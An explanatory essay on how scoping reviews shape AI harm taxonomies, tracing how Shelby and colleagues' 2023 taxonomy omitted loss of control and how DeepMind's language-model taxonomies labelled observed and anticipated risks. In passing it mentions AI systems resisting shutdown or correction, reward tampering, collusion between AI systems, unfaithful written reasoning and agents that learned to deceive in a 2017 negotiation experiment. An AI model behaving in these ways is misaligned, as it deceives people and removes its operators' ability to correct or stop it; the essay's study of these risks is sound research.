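# How literature reviews shape AI harm taxonomies, and why they favour documented harms

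## How a set of documents becomes a list of harms

An AI harm taxonomy sorts the damage that AI systems cause or might cause into categories. People use these taxonomies to look for harms before a launch, record them afterwards, or assess how serious they are. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes harm taxonomies as central to risk management in aerospace, defence and healthcare. The most general AI taxonomies come largely from intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and are used for incident reporting, risk management and ethical design.

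Many teams build a taxonomy by collecting published papers, or reports of AI systems going wrong, noting every harm the documents describe, and sorting the notes into groups. Critics object that this procedure favours harms that somebody has already observed and written up, and that it leaves too little room for the risks of systems nobody has deployed yet. Whether the objection holds for a given taxonomy depends on the team's decisions about definitions, search terms and labels.

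### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage to a person, a group, an institution or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a capability or a fault, whether or not any harm has followed. Risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity.

These definitions follow safety engineering closely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is acceptably safe, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy for speech generators, defines harm as value loss or damage to people, while *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also counts damage to assets and the environment. A reviewer who takes the narrower definition literally would not count a polluted river as a harm.

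In an example from the same 2026 paper, a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups is a hazard. To turn that hazard into a risk, an assessor has to add how bad the result could be and how likely it is. The paper rates the severity as "critical" because several people could suffer physical or mental injury.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) places sources of risk causally upstream of harms. Engineers can observe a hazard in a laboratory, before the system has had much chance to hurt anyone. A documented harm, meaning one that a study, news story, court record or incident report describes as having happened, usually appears only after deployment. Until then there is at most an anticipated risk, which somebody has described but nobody has yet observed in that kind of system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare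 and colleagues (2026) find that some risks at the frontier of AI capabilities already come with documented harms, while others remain more uncertain but could be severe. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them, is one of the uncertain risks and a convenient test case for how a review treats them.

### What a scoping review is for

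The usual method for building a taxonomy from papers is the scoping review, a structured search that maps what people have written on a subject, generally without grading the evidence. Arksey and O'Malley, two social policy researchers, set out the first framework for it in *Scoping Studies* (2005), using as their example a review of services that support carers of people with mental health problems. A scoping review is broader than a systematic review, which addresses a narrow question, such as whether a treatment works, using studies that pass a quality check.

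Arksey and O'Malley gave four reasons for doing a scoping study: to gauge the extent and nature of research on a topic, to decide whether a full systematic review is worthwhile, to summarise findings for people without time to read them, and to find gaps in the literature. None of these involves estimating how likely or how bad anything is. They also stated that a scoping study does not weigh the evidence, because it does not assess quality.

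Reviewers now commonly report their work against a checklist called PRISMA-ScR. Tricco, Lillie and colleagues (2018), in *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)*, developed it with a panel of 24 experts who scored candidate items over three rounds. It has 20 required items and 2 optional ones on quality appraisal. Expert opinion, policy documents, blogs and interviews can all count as evidence. The general method doesn't require that a harm has happened, so a scoping review can include a memo that predicts a catastrophe on the same footing as a court record of a wrongful arrest.

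The choices made in a review matter more because many reviews are written for governments and policymakers. *Scoping reviews* (Peters, Marnie and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which they were the intended audience for 262 of 494 scoping reviews.

### Where a risk can drop out

Arksey and O'Malley divided the review process into five stages: define the question, find studies, select among them, chart their contents, and collate the results. For a harm taxonomy, it helps to divide these stages further, because a risk from an undeployed system can be left out at several points within them.

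The review team first decides what "harm" means. Arksey and O'Malley had the same trouble defining "services to support carers", and they advised starting with a wide definition and narrowing it only after seeing how much material exists. With AI, the difficulty is often whether to count harms that haven't happened yet. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a scoping review of 172 sources, defines harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation". Read literally, this definition excludes undeployed systems.

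Reviewers next choose search terms and databases. A search for "algorithmic harm" will not return a paper that uses only the terms "misalignment" or "catastrophic risk". Databases also vary widely in how many references they return. Arksey and O'Malley searched sixteen; four returned fewer than ten references each, while two medical databases returned more than 1,500 each. They also noted a Western, and particularly American, slant in what databases hold. To compensate, they checked reference lists, searched key journals by hand and wrote to organisations, but only 112 of their 3,867 references came from outside the electronic databases. Work on future AI systems often appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts, which a database of peer-reviewed computing papers may not cover. Following citations helps somewhat, but probably least where two research communities rarely cite each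 other. A review also cannot include a risk that people began to describe after its last search.

Screening removes most of what the search found. Two reviewers apply the inclusion criteria, the rules that decide which documents enter, first to the citations and abstracts and then to full texts. In the carers' review, this reduced 3,867 references to a corpus, or final set of included documents, of 204 articles. A criterion such as "reports empirical evidence of harm" openly excludes every prediction. Other losses are harder to notice. Arksey and O'Malley wrote their criteria after they had become familiar with the literature, and Peters and colleagues accept late changes to criteria if reviewers report them. The practice is sensible, but it lets whatever is plentiful in the literature shape the reviewers' idea of what is relevant. A reviewer who screens abstracts will also probably reject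 a paper on training methods that explains only in its sixth section how the trained system could come to deceive its operators.

The team next codes the corpus, which means labelling passages so that similar ones can be grouped. It may develop the codes from the texts or fix a list beforehand; *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* allows both in a scoping review. If the list comes from older taxonomies, it may have no label for a passage on loss of control. The charting form, a spreadsheet with one row per document, can have a similar effect. Arksey and O'Malley recorded study populations, outcome measures and results for each study. An equivalent form for AI might have a column for who suffered the harm, which would be blank for a predicted harm.

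Many teams stop reviewing documents at saturation, the point at which further documents yield no new codes, as Shelby and colleagues did. Arksey and O'Malley reached a similar point when reference lists stopped yielding new titles. Saturation is good evidence that continuing the same search would add little, but weak evidence about papers the search never reached or topics that are rare among the documents it found.

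Reviewers then merge the raw codes, because they overlap. Combining "financial loss" with "economic damage" loses nothing. Combining "the system ignored a stop command" with "the system crashed" under the heading of malfunction erases the difference between a machine that fails to work and one that works against its operator. Any grouping loses some distinctions in this way. Arksey and O'Malley grouped their 204 articles under 11 types of intervention and admitted that this tended to obscure the original authors' theoretical positions.

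Finally, the team names the categories. If they name each cluster after its most frequent term, the name comes from the widely published harm, and the rare risk is listed as a minor example or left out.

Arksey and O'Malley offered a partial remedy, an optional consultation with people outside the literature. They consulted national bodies, local managers and practitioners, and carers. Published studies had mostly measured carers' burden, stress and knowledge, but the people consulted also raised effects on the whole family and long-term outcomes for society. Peters and colleagues also expect consultation to reveal emerging priorities that are missing from the literature, which people reviewing AI risks would want to find. But the panel behind PRISMA-ScR could not agree on consultation and removed it from the checklist, reasoning that it could accompany any kind of evidence synthesis, so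 a team can satisfy every item without consulting anyone.

### Omission, underweighting and reclassification

People who complain that a taxonomy "misses" a risk may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Omission, where the taxonomy has no category for the risk, is the easiest problem to check for in the finished list and the hardest to trace to its cause. Under PRISMA-ScR, reviewers publish the full search strategy for at least one database, along with how many papers they excluded at each stage and why. An outsider can therefore see whether the screening rules removed the risk. Papers that the search failed to return aren't listed among the exclusions, so to check for those, the outsider has to test the published search terms on papers known to discuss the risk.

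A taxonomy underweights a risk when it includes the risk as a category but lists too few entries under it, perhaps with no subcategories. Some risks warrant only a few entries, so a critic who claims underweighting has to show that the risk deserves more, using an estimate of its likelihood and severity from another source.

Reclassification places material about one harm under the name of a more familiar one. Papers on AI systems that evade shutdown might appear under "malfunction" or "cybersecurity". A critic who reads only the category names won't find loss of control and will report it as missing, even though the entries cover it. This classification can be defensible, for instance when the same safeguard addresses both problems. It does damage when a developer using the list tests for crashes, marks "malfunction" as done, and never considers a system that resists correction.

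### A hypothetical review of 200 papers

Suppose 200 papers are relevant to a review. Sixty discuss biased screening of job applicants, and two discuss the risk of losing control of AI systems. The reviewer has time to read 85 papers and picks them at random.

To miss B, the reviewer must leave both B papers in the unread pile. The chance that one of them lands there is 115/200. Given that, the chance that the other does too is 114/199. Multiplying the two gives

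(115 × 114) / (200 × 199) = 13,110 / 39,800 ≈ 0.33.

This reviewer therefore omits B one time in three, despite having no prejudice against it. The reviewer would miss A only if all sixty of its papers went unread, and the chance of that is below one in a quintillion. To get the risk of missing B below 5%, the reviewer would have to read 155 of the 200 papers.

Even when the reviewer finds B, it may not keep its own category. The reviewer finds exactly one of the two B papers about 49% of the time and both about 18% of the time, compared with an average of 25 or 26 papers on A. The most likely outcome is a category that rests on a single source, and a team that wants a tidy taxonomy will be tempted to merge it into a larger one.

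A saturation rule, such as stopping once 20 papers in a row have produced no new code, does little to help. A random 20 of the 200 papers will include neither B paper about 81% of the time, so the reviewer should expect such a run even while both are still unread.

All of this assumes random selection, but real reviews select papers by search terms. If the B papers never use the reviewer's terms, the chance of missing B is 100%, whether there are two such papers or two thousand. Reading more papers reduces the sampling error but not the search error, so the search terms are probably the first thing to check when judging a real taxonomy.

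The ratio of 60 papers on A to 2 on B measures how much attention researchers have given each harm. Researchers write about topics that they have data on, that funders pay for and that conference organisers invite, and a fashionable prediction can attract hundreds of papers just as a recorded harm can. Risk depends on likelihood and severity, and a publication count measures neither. The ratio therefore cannot show that A is the greater danger or that reviewers have neglected B.

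Literature reviews can also include harms that have not yet happened. Researchers publish forecasts and step-by-step accounts of how a system could cause harm, and a review can collect these as readily as case studies. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a review of 74 risk frameworks, takes risks as its subject. If a review leaves out future harms, the cause should be visible in its definition of harm, search terms, screening rules or coding, and finding it requires following that review from its inclusion criteria to its categories.

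## A scoping review of 172 sources on algorithmic harm

Shelby and colleagues closely followed the stages of a scoping review to build the taxonomy they published in 2023, and their paper gives most of the numbers needed to trace the process. Eleven researchers, nine of them at Google, wrote it for AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They asked which harms computing researchers had described, where those researchers agreed on terms, and what the literature lacked.

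The review's taxonomy has five categories. Representational harms occur when a system's outputs stereotype, demean or erase social groups. Allocative harms occur when a system withholds resources such as housing, jobs or credit from groups that already have less. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people because of who they are. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, for instance through stalking or loss of privacy. Societal harms affect institutions, economies or ecosystems. The categories divide into 20 subtypes, none of which describes an AI system that its operators cannot correct or stop.

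### What the definition let in

The review's definition of harm ties harm to what people experience once a system is in use, but it seems to have excluded very few documents, so it probably explains little of that gap. During screening, the team kept documents that described or discussed algorithmic technologies together with harms or adverse impacts from them. A paper that predicts a harm would meet this criterion because it discusses one.

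The finished taxonomy does include predictions. Shelby and colleagues illustrate economic loss with a warning from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and others that language models may produce content that draws on artists' ideas and makes their work less profitable. They also list technological unemployment and the possibility that image generators will undermine creative economies. Loss of control could have entered the same way if the team had found a document with a passage on it and given that passage its own code.

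### Eight phrases and a trail of citations

The team searched full texts and metadata in the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, for eight phrases. These were "AI harm", "ML harm" (for machine learning), "data harm", "algorithmic harm", "sociotechnical harm", "representational harm", "allocative harm" and "harm(s) taxonomy". The search returned 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates.

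The researchers then followed citations, searched the output of campaigning and professional organisations, and drew on their own knowledge and contacts. Their sources included NIST (the US standards agency), the research institute Data & Society, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported events. These methods added 125 documents, bringing the total to 210. The researchers excluded 38 and kept 172.

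In Arksey and O'Malley's review of services for carers, about 3% of references came from outside the electronic databases, and screening removed 95% of the references. In the algorithmic harm review, about 60% of the candidates came from outside the database search, and screening removed 18%. The 38 rejected documents include some whose full text the team could not get, and the methods section doesn't count these separately. Even so, screening seems unlikely to explain a missing category. If loss of control dropped out, it probably did so before screening, because the search missed the relevant papers, or afterwards, when the team merged its codes.

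By following citations, Shelby and colleagues found heavily cited work in sociology and in science and technology studies, which made the review broader than the eight phrases alone would have. But whether this method finds research on loss of control depends on how often people who write about "algorithmic harm" cite people who write about AI safety.

The team finished identifying sources in July 2022, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the corpus predates research on the chatbots and agents that followed.

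### How five categories formed

Two researchers read each source in full and independently recorded in a spreadsheet its year and venue of publication and how it defined or framed harm. They gave each new kind of harm a new code and logged repeat encounters with harms they had already coded, until they judged that they had reached saturation.

The review did not record whether a harm had happened, how likely it was or how bad it would be. Measured and conjectured harms therefore have the same standing in its taxonomy. One study in the taxonomy found that speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. That disparity was observed, while the effect of language models on artists' income was a forecast, but the category names do not show the difference.

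To merge the codes, the team used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers discuss their disagreements openly and accept that their own standpoint affects how they read the data. They folded "physical injury" into "physical harm", and grouped online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent under a provisional theme of hate, harassment and violence. If a cluster had a dominant term, judged by how often the literature cited it, and that term was broad enough to cover the rest, they used it as the cluster's name. They did three rounds of clustering and kept the number of categories manageable because they had in mind a user who knew little about harms.

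Three of the five categories already had established names. The machine learning community had discussed allocative harms since at least 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues presented a paper on them. "Quality of service" came from a 2020 Microsoft report on a fairness toolkit. The team developed the interpersonal and societal categories only while sorting what was left.

The frequency count is somewhat circular. "Allocative harm" and "representational harm" were search phrases, so the search favoured papers that use them, and they will tend to appear common in a count of those papers. The problem is probably modest, because the team also found strong agreement on "quality of service", which was not a search phrase. Most of the codes also ended up in the interpersonal and societal categories, whose names were not search phrases either. The search terms may have influenced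 which names looked authoritative more than which harms were included.

A harm that is rarely described in the literature can still enter the taxonomy. Shelby and colleagues found 14 kinds of representational harm, judged them equivalent to six that Jared Katzman and colleagues had proposed for image-tagging systems, and adopted those six names. One of the six, "alienating social groups", refers to a system that fails to acknowledge how people's membership of a group bears on what a picture shows. Shelby and colleagues report that they found no other work in their corpus that described it. A subtype that rests on one source would normally be a strong candidate for merging, but this one stayed because the earlier taxonomy already included it.

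So the schemes a team builds on can matter as much as the number of papers it finds. This team built on schemes from fairness research. If it had started from a taxonomy that included loss of control, it might have kept that category despite equally thin evidence.

### From 169 codes to 20 subtypes

Shelby and colleagues give the number of initial codes for each category, which makes it possible to see how far the merging went.

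| Category | Initial codes | Final subtypes | Codes per subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Allocative | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Quality of service | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Interpersonal | 66 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Societal | 68 | 5 | 13.6 |
| Total | 169 | 20 | 8.5 |

The interpersonal and societal categories contain 134 of the 169 codes (79%), but only nine of the 20 subtypes. The taxonomy may divide the harms that fairness researchers have studied longest into fine detail and group the rest into a few broad subtypes, but the counts alone don't establish this.

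The codes are hard to compare because they differ in breadth. "Doxxing", the publication of someone's private details, is a single tactic, while the erosion of democracy covers a great deal of political science. The paper also uses different terms for what it counts: "kinds" of representational harm, "articulations" of quality-of-service harm and "thematic codes" elsewhere. A settled vocabulary will also produce fewer codes. If most researchers use "stereotyping" for the same thing, it yields one code, whereas a topic without agreed terms yields a dozen near-synonyms that a careful team ought to merge. A high ratio could therefore be a sign that the team merged near-synonyms carefully.

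The contents of the subtypes are more informative. Under technology-facilitated violence, the team placed trolling, cyberstalking, cyberbullying, doxxing and several forms of sexual harassment. These overlap, often have the same victims and call for related safeguards, so merging them loses relatively little information. Political and civic harms include election interference, censorship, weapons of war, wrongful arrest and errors in court transcripts. Preventing transcription errors requires quite different tools from controlling a weapon. Merging therefore seems to have lost more information in the societal category, even though its ratio is the lower of the two.

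The number of codes in a category, like the number of papers on a harm, does not measure risk.

### Looking for loss of control

One of the interpersonal subtypes, "loss of agency or control", covers cases in which the use or abuse of an algorithmic system reduces a person's autonomy. Companies and agencies profile people and sort them in ways that affect their access to basic services, sometimes with no means of appeal. Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, may push people towards harmful identities, such as those tied to white supremacy or disordered eating. Content creators make their work more conventional to stay visible.

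Shelby and colleagues give the example of a photo recommender that showed a user a picture of their dead mother during working hours. The user stopped to think about it and was distracted for the rest of the day.

This is a real harm, but it has little in common with loss of control over an AI system. The person in the example has lost some control over their own attention, but the company that runs the recommender can still change it or switch it off. In a loss-of-control case, the operator can no longer do that. The user therefore needs settings, consent and a right of appeal, while an operator facing loss of control needs containment, monitoring and a reliable way to shut the system down. A product team that looked up "control" in the taxonomy would find only the user's problem.

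The taxonomy's closest match to loss of control is "flash crashes", which it mentions under macro socio-economic harms. These are sudden market collapses that can follow when automated financial systems fail at scale. A flash crash arguably meets the definition of loss of control for a short time, because the systems act faster than people can correct them. However, the taxonomy mentions it only as an example in a passage on economic power and doesn't give it its own subtype.

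One citation suggests, but does not establish, that Shelby and colleagues read papers on loss of control and filed them under other names. They cite "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", a two-page 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, for financial harm and for technological unemployment. But they also cite methods papers and works of social theory that contributed no harms to the taxonomy, so a citation alone does not put the article among the 172 coded sources. To call this reclassification, a critic would have to show that the article was in the corpus and that the team had coded its long-term concerns as something else. The citation shows only that the team knew of work on long-term concerns. Their reference list also includes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with "forecasting" in its subtitle.

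The taxonomy has no entry for loss of control. On this evidence, that absence is better described as an omission, which most likely happened during the search.

### Two research communities and their words

That explanation requires researchers on AI ethics and AI safety to use different words for different risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tested this on 3,555 papers. Their ethics corpus has 1,775 papers from 2018 onwards, taken from AIES and from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It covers the complete AIES proceedings, so it includes the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. They assembled the safety corpus of 1,780 papers, dated up to July 2025, from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

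In titles and abstracts, terms for racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse (being unable to challenge an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Terms for catastrophic risk, technical bugs, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar data appeared almost only in the safety papers.

The risks differed too. Concerns mostly confined to safety papers included:

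- outsiders who tamper with the reward signal that scores an agent's behaviour;
- agents that improve themselves repeatedly;
- collusion between several AI systems;
- written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Ethics papers had their own near-exclusive concerns, among them algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent, and unequal effects on the environment.

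Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that ethics researchers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers have mainly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. If so, a review can lean towards documented harms just because it searches for terms that ethics researchers use, even if its rules don't exclude predicted harms.

Many safety terms also name hazards. A researcher can show in a simulation that an outsider could corrupt an agent's reward signal, and describe the result as a weakness in training without using the word "harm". The eight phrases that Shelby and colleagues searched for would not match such a paper, and their screening might also exclude it because nobody in it suffers an adverse impact.

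Ethics and safety researchers both write about opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and systems given data unlike their training data, but they often approach these subjects differently. On opaque models, for example, ethics researchers have asked whether a person can understand and act on the explanation of an automated decision, while safety researchers have concentrated on learning what happens inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. A reviewer who searches for one field's approach to a shared topic could still miss much of the other field's work on it.

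Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. They also sorted papers by how far each one engages with the other field's arguments and combines the two sets of concerns, and classed 95.4% as "disengaged".

The 95.4% figure includes papers that mention the other field in passing, as well as papers on narrow technical subjects where there was no particular reason to mention it. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. When the two researchers labelled 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own labels, so the later figures are not fully independent checks.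 The 75% figure is more useful for judging a citation search, though it also depends on the model, which recorded whether each paper referred to the other field.

About 4% of the ethics papers fell outside the disengaged group. If the 172 sources behind the 2023 taxonomy resembled that corpus, around seven of them would do more than mention AI safety, and two or three of those would reject its framing, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control are based on abilities AI systems often lack. This is only a rough illustration, because the 172 sources include sociology, journalism and reports by campaigning groups, and the ethics corpus runs three years past the end of the team's search. Still, a handful of papers would provide little basis for a category in a review that names its categories after frequently cited terms.

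Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined the two fields largely by where papers appeared and who wrote them, and they excluded self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which tries to combine the two. Some separation between the fields was therefore built into the study, which weakens it as evidence here. One author assigned the risk categories, with no independent check. The study also didn't measure how many safety papers contain phrases such as "AI harm", which is the point at issue here.

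Somebody could test it with little effort, because the annotated lists of papers are public. A team planning a review could run its draft search terms on both lists and see what share of each they return. The eight phrases from 2022 would be a good first test. If a search returned only a small share of the safety list, that would suggest adding terms such as "loss of control", "misalignment" or "reward tampering".

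Extra search terms would not find papers that the database does not hold. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added preprints from laboratories' websites. A reviewer would have to do something similar.

A better search could also create a problem later in the review. Suppose the 2022 team had found ten papers on losing control of AI systems. The codes from those papers would have been close to an existing cluster about autonomy, profiling and recommenders, and the team would probably have taken the name and the example from the more frequently cited material. Loss of control would then have been classified as a different harm instead of being omitted. A team that widens its search should therefore also decide in advance when a small cluster can be its own category.

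### Limits that the team acknowledged

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They point out that research priorities, access to resources, themed conferences and calls for papers all influence what computing researchers write about. Their corpus consists mainly of academic and similar literature in English, favours Western perspectives, and leaves out much of the work of community campaigners. They add that there may be many types of harm that scholars have not recognised, and that people may anticipate the effects of emerging technologies without fully knowing them.

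They also describe a paradox. A taxonomy helps a team look beyond its own members' concerns, but it can also hinder users' imagination and draw their attention away from harms it doesn't list. They ask users to keep thinking about novel harms and warn against treating the taxonomy as final or using it to calculate how harmful a system is overall.

The team carried out the optional consultation stage, which might have exposed some of the gaps. Between April and September 2022, four authors took stakeholders through the draft and asked them what was missing. The participants were product and programme managers in responsible AI, engineers working on fairness, researchers in product policy, and a group of AI ethicists and social scientists. They suggested further references and clearer wording. However, the team had found them through its own networks, and none of the four groups had technical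 AI safety as its stated field, so they were not well placed to notice what was missing from the reading they largely shared with the team.

In a section on the tension between known and emergent harms, the paper also argues that teams anticipate harms best when they have a specific use in mind, because they can then ask who will be affected and how. Some links between systems and harms are fairly stable. For example, a model trained on text from an unequal society will probably reproduce stereotypes unless somebody intervenes. Harms can also lead to other harms, as when a speech recogniser works badly for some job applicants and they lose opportunities as a result.

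Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that harms are harder to predict for novel systems, such as code generators and text-to-image models. Practitioners may have to do this before there are any users, or even a prototype, and there may be little research to consult. Shelby and colleagues recommend starting with the record of earlier harms and interpreting it in the new context.

The advice amounts to reasoning by analogy, which works best when the new system closely resembles the old ones. It works well for image generators, because earlier image search engines had returned stereotyped pictures of occupations and a team could reasonably expect the same from a model that draws them. It works less well for code generators. A team that worked through the 20 subtypes in 2022 would probably have thought of programmers losing work or skills, and perhaps of code that exposes private data, but nothing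 in the list would have prompted it to ask what might happen once a system could run the code it had written.

### A vocabulary for people who build products

Shelby and colleagues wanted the taxonomy to give engineers, policy staff and researchers shared terms for algorithmic harms. These groups were using different words for the same harms and the same words for different ones, which made it hard to work together. The terms cover several levels of detail, so that a policy team could talk about allocative harm in general while an engineer tested for one specific form of it. Much of the criticism judges the taxonomy as a survey of AI risk, which is a broader purpose than the one it was made for. Shelby and colleagues also gave priority, where they could, to the way marginalised communities describe what has happened to them. They base this choice on feminist standpoint theory, the view that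 a person's social position affects what they are able to know.

Starting from lived experience reveals harms that a technical assessment would miss. An engineer testing a speech recogniser can find that it makes nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers. Researchers had to work with the speakers themselves to learn that people change how they talk to be understood, and that they experience this as extra work and as a sign that the product was not meant for them. The taxonomy records these effects as separate subtypes, "increased labor" and "alienation".

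Some of the harms on the list involve no malfunction. One woman kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app what had happened. The software may have been working as its developers intended, in which case a search for faults would have found nothing. Shelby and colleagues consider taxonomies organised around system failures useful for examining how a technology can go wrong, but often limited in showing who or what gets hurt.

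This defence works against the complaint that the team should have written a forecast. It works less well against the complaint about loss of control, because the team promises in the abstract to help practitioners "better anticipate consequences of the systems they build". The taxonomy can probably do that for a recommender, a hiring tool or a speech recogniser. But an organisation that used it as the only checklist for a highly autonomous agent would be relying on it for harms the 172 sources were unlikely to cover, and ignoring the team's warning that the list is not comprehensive.

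## A language model taxonomy that separates observed from anticipated risks

The forecast about artists' income that Shelby and colleagues listed beside measured harms came from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The DeepMind researchers had labelled it a risk that nobody had yet observed, but Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy omitted that label. Because DeepMind's taxonomy includes predictions and labels them as such, it is a good test of whether a taxonomy can cover future harms without obscuring which harms have been observed.

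There are two versions. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks from language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, condensed the report for the FAccT conference. The six areas in the 2022 version are:

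- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion;
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
- misinformation;
- malicious uses;
- harms from human-computer interaction;
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

The 2022 abstract also mentions 21 risks, but the headings contain only 20, ten observed and ten anticipated. The difference seems to come from editing. The team moved the risk of leading users into unethical acts into an entry on bad advice, combined two entries on inferring secrets, and divided an entry on exploiting users' trust into two.

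### Workshops and a literature review

According to the 2022 paper, the team started with horizon-scanning workshops, in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee problems. It then reviewed the literature to deepen its understanding and check for gaps. The review covered gender studies, philosophy, political science, research on safety and robustness, policy papers, reports by civil society groups and news articles. The 2021 account gives a different order, in which the team collected risks from the literature and then added others from its own experience.

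Workshops matter here because a participant can propose a risk that no paper describes. In the review by Shelby and colleagues, a harm could be coded only if a document described it. But outsiders can check much less of the workshop method, because neither account of it gives search terms, a count of documents or a list of the risks that participants proposed and the team rejected. If a risk is missing, a reader often can't tell whether nobody proposed it or the team rejected it.

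The team deliberately left loss of control out of the taxonomy. It had read AI safety research, so it did not lack the vocabulary to describe the risk. The 2021 paper excluded risks that depend on capabilities "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art", along with risks from superintelligence. The 2022 paper covered only risks from current models and referred readers elsewhere for longer-term concerns. It also left out harms from training models, risks tied to most specific applications, and models that combine text with images or robotics.

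A stated exclusion is better than a hidden one because readers know to look elsewhere. But this one rested on a guess about the pace of progress, and such guesses go out of date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden loss of control among three risks that form the basis of the capability tests leading AI companies typically run. So by 2025, a topic the DeepMind team had left to other work in 2021 was part of ordinary safety testing, though these tests are for finding hazards and their existence doesn't show that anyone has been harmed.

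### What counted as observed

The 2022 team called a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was no such evidence yet but the team considered it "sufficiently likely to merit attention". The team gave no probabilities and didn't explain how it decided which risks were likely enough.

A risk can meet the definition of "observed" without anyone having been harmed. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. In another, a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to kill themselves. Both results are alarming, but they are evidence of a hazard rather than a documented harm. The chatbot Lee Luda did cause documented harm when it disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which prompted a class-action lawsuit against its maker, ScatterLab. Weidinger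 and colleagues labelled the risks behind all three cases "observed".

The team also applied the "observed" label inconsistently. It marked the reinforcement of gender stereotypes as observed, largely because of studies of voice assistants, although most dialogue tools at the time did not run on language models. Yet it marked the exploitation of users' trust as anticipated, despite studies of people confiding in human-like chatbots built on similar technology. It also marked environmental harm from operating models as observed, even though most evidence on energy use concerned training, which the team had ruled out of scope.

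Disinformation was labelled an anticipated risk in the 2021 version and an observed risk in the 2022 version. Both versions cite research in which machine-written fake news passed as human, and the case of a student who used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news. The 2022 paper adds a study of propaganda to its summary of the evidence, but it describes no actual disinformation campaign run with a language model. The team seems mostly to have changed its mind about how much evidence was enough. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated, though the summary table still cites a source as evidence for it.

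### Forecasts that start from older technology

According to the 2022 abstract, the team based its anticipated risks on assessments of other language technologies. In practice, this means arguing that a language model could cause the same harm as, for example, a customer-service chatbot, or worse. This approach works much better for familiar harms in a new setting than for unprecedented ones, which have no older system to serve as evidence, even when there is a good argument from the new system's design. For example, studying a voice assistant could not have shown whether a much more capable system might resist being shut down.

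The entry on surveillance fits this explanation. Mass surveillance once required millions of human analysts, but machine learning tools were already automating the work. The team only had to add that language models might make surveillance cheaper and more effective.

The entry on creative work fits less well. As its precedent, the team cited "patent-busting", in which a company makes a product different enough from a patented one to avoid infringement but similar enough to take its market. The standard example is a drug. The team added that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had produced stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett. Drug patents are not a language technology, so the team drew its analogies more widely than the abstract suggests. But the harm, loss of income to a cheap substitute, was an old one.

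The team warned that conversational agents might learn to manipulate people in pursuit of a goal, by deceiving them or exploiting their cognitive biases. It cited a 2017 experiment in which two AI agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The experiment harmed nobody, so the precedent was a hazard seen in a laboratory. A fairly novel risk could therefore enter the list if somebody had built a small system that showed the behaviour.

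The rule favours risks with precedents, but an experiment can count as a precedent, so the bias is weaker than a preference for documented harms. Loss of control might have qualified based on laboratory work if the team's limits on scope had not excluded it.

### How the 2023 follow-up changed the record

A year later, much of the same group extended the taxonomy to systems that produce images, audio and video. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) defined established risks by observed instances of harm, and emerging risks by the foreseeable capabilities of AI systems. In principle, at least, a worrying test result was no longer enough to make a risk established, and a forecast no longer had to be based on an older technology.

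They also divided the evidence into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system does, the human interaction layer covers its effects on the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. With misinformation, a test can show that a model produces false statements, but finding out whether people believe them takes a study of users, and finding out whether public trust in news has suffered takes much larger studies. The three layers let a researcher record solid evidence at one and an open question at another, which a single "observed" label would not.

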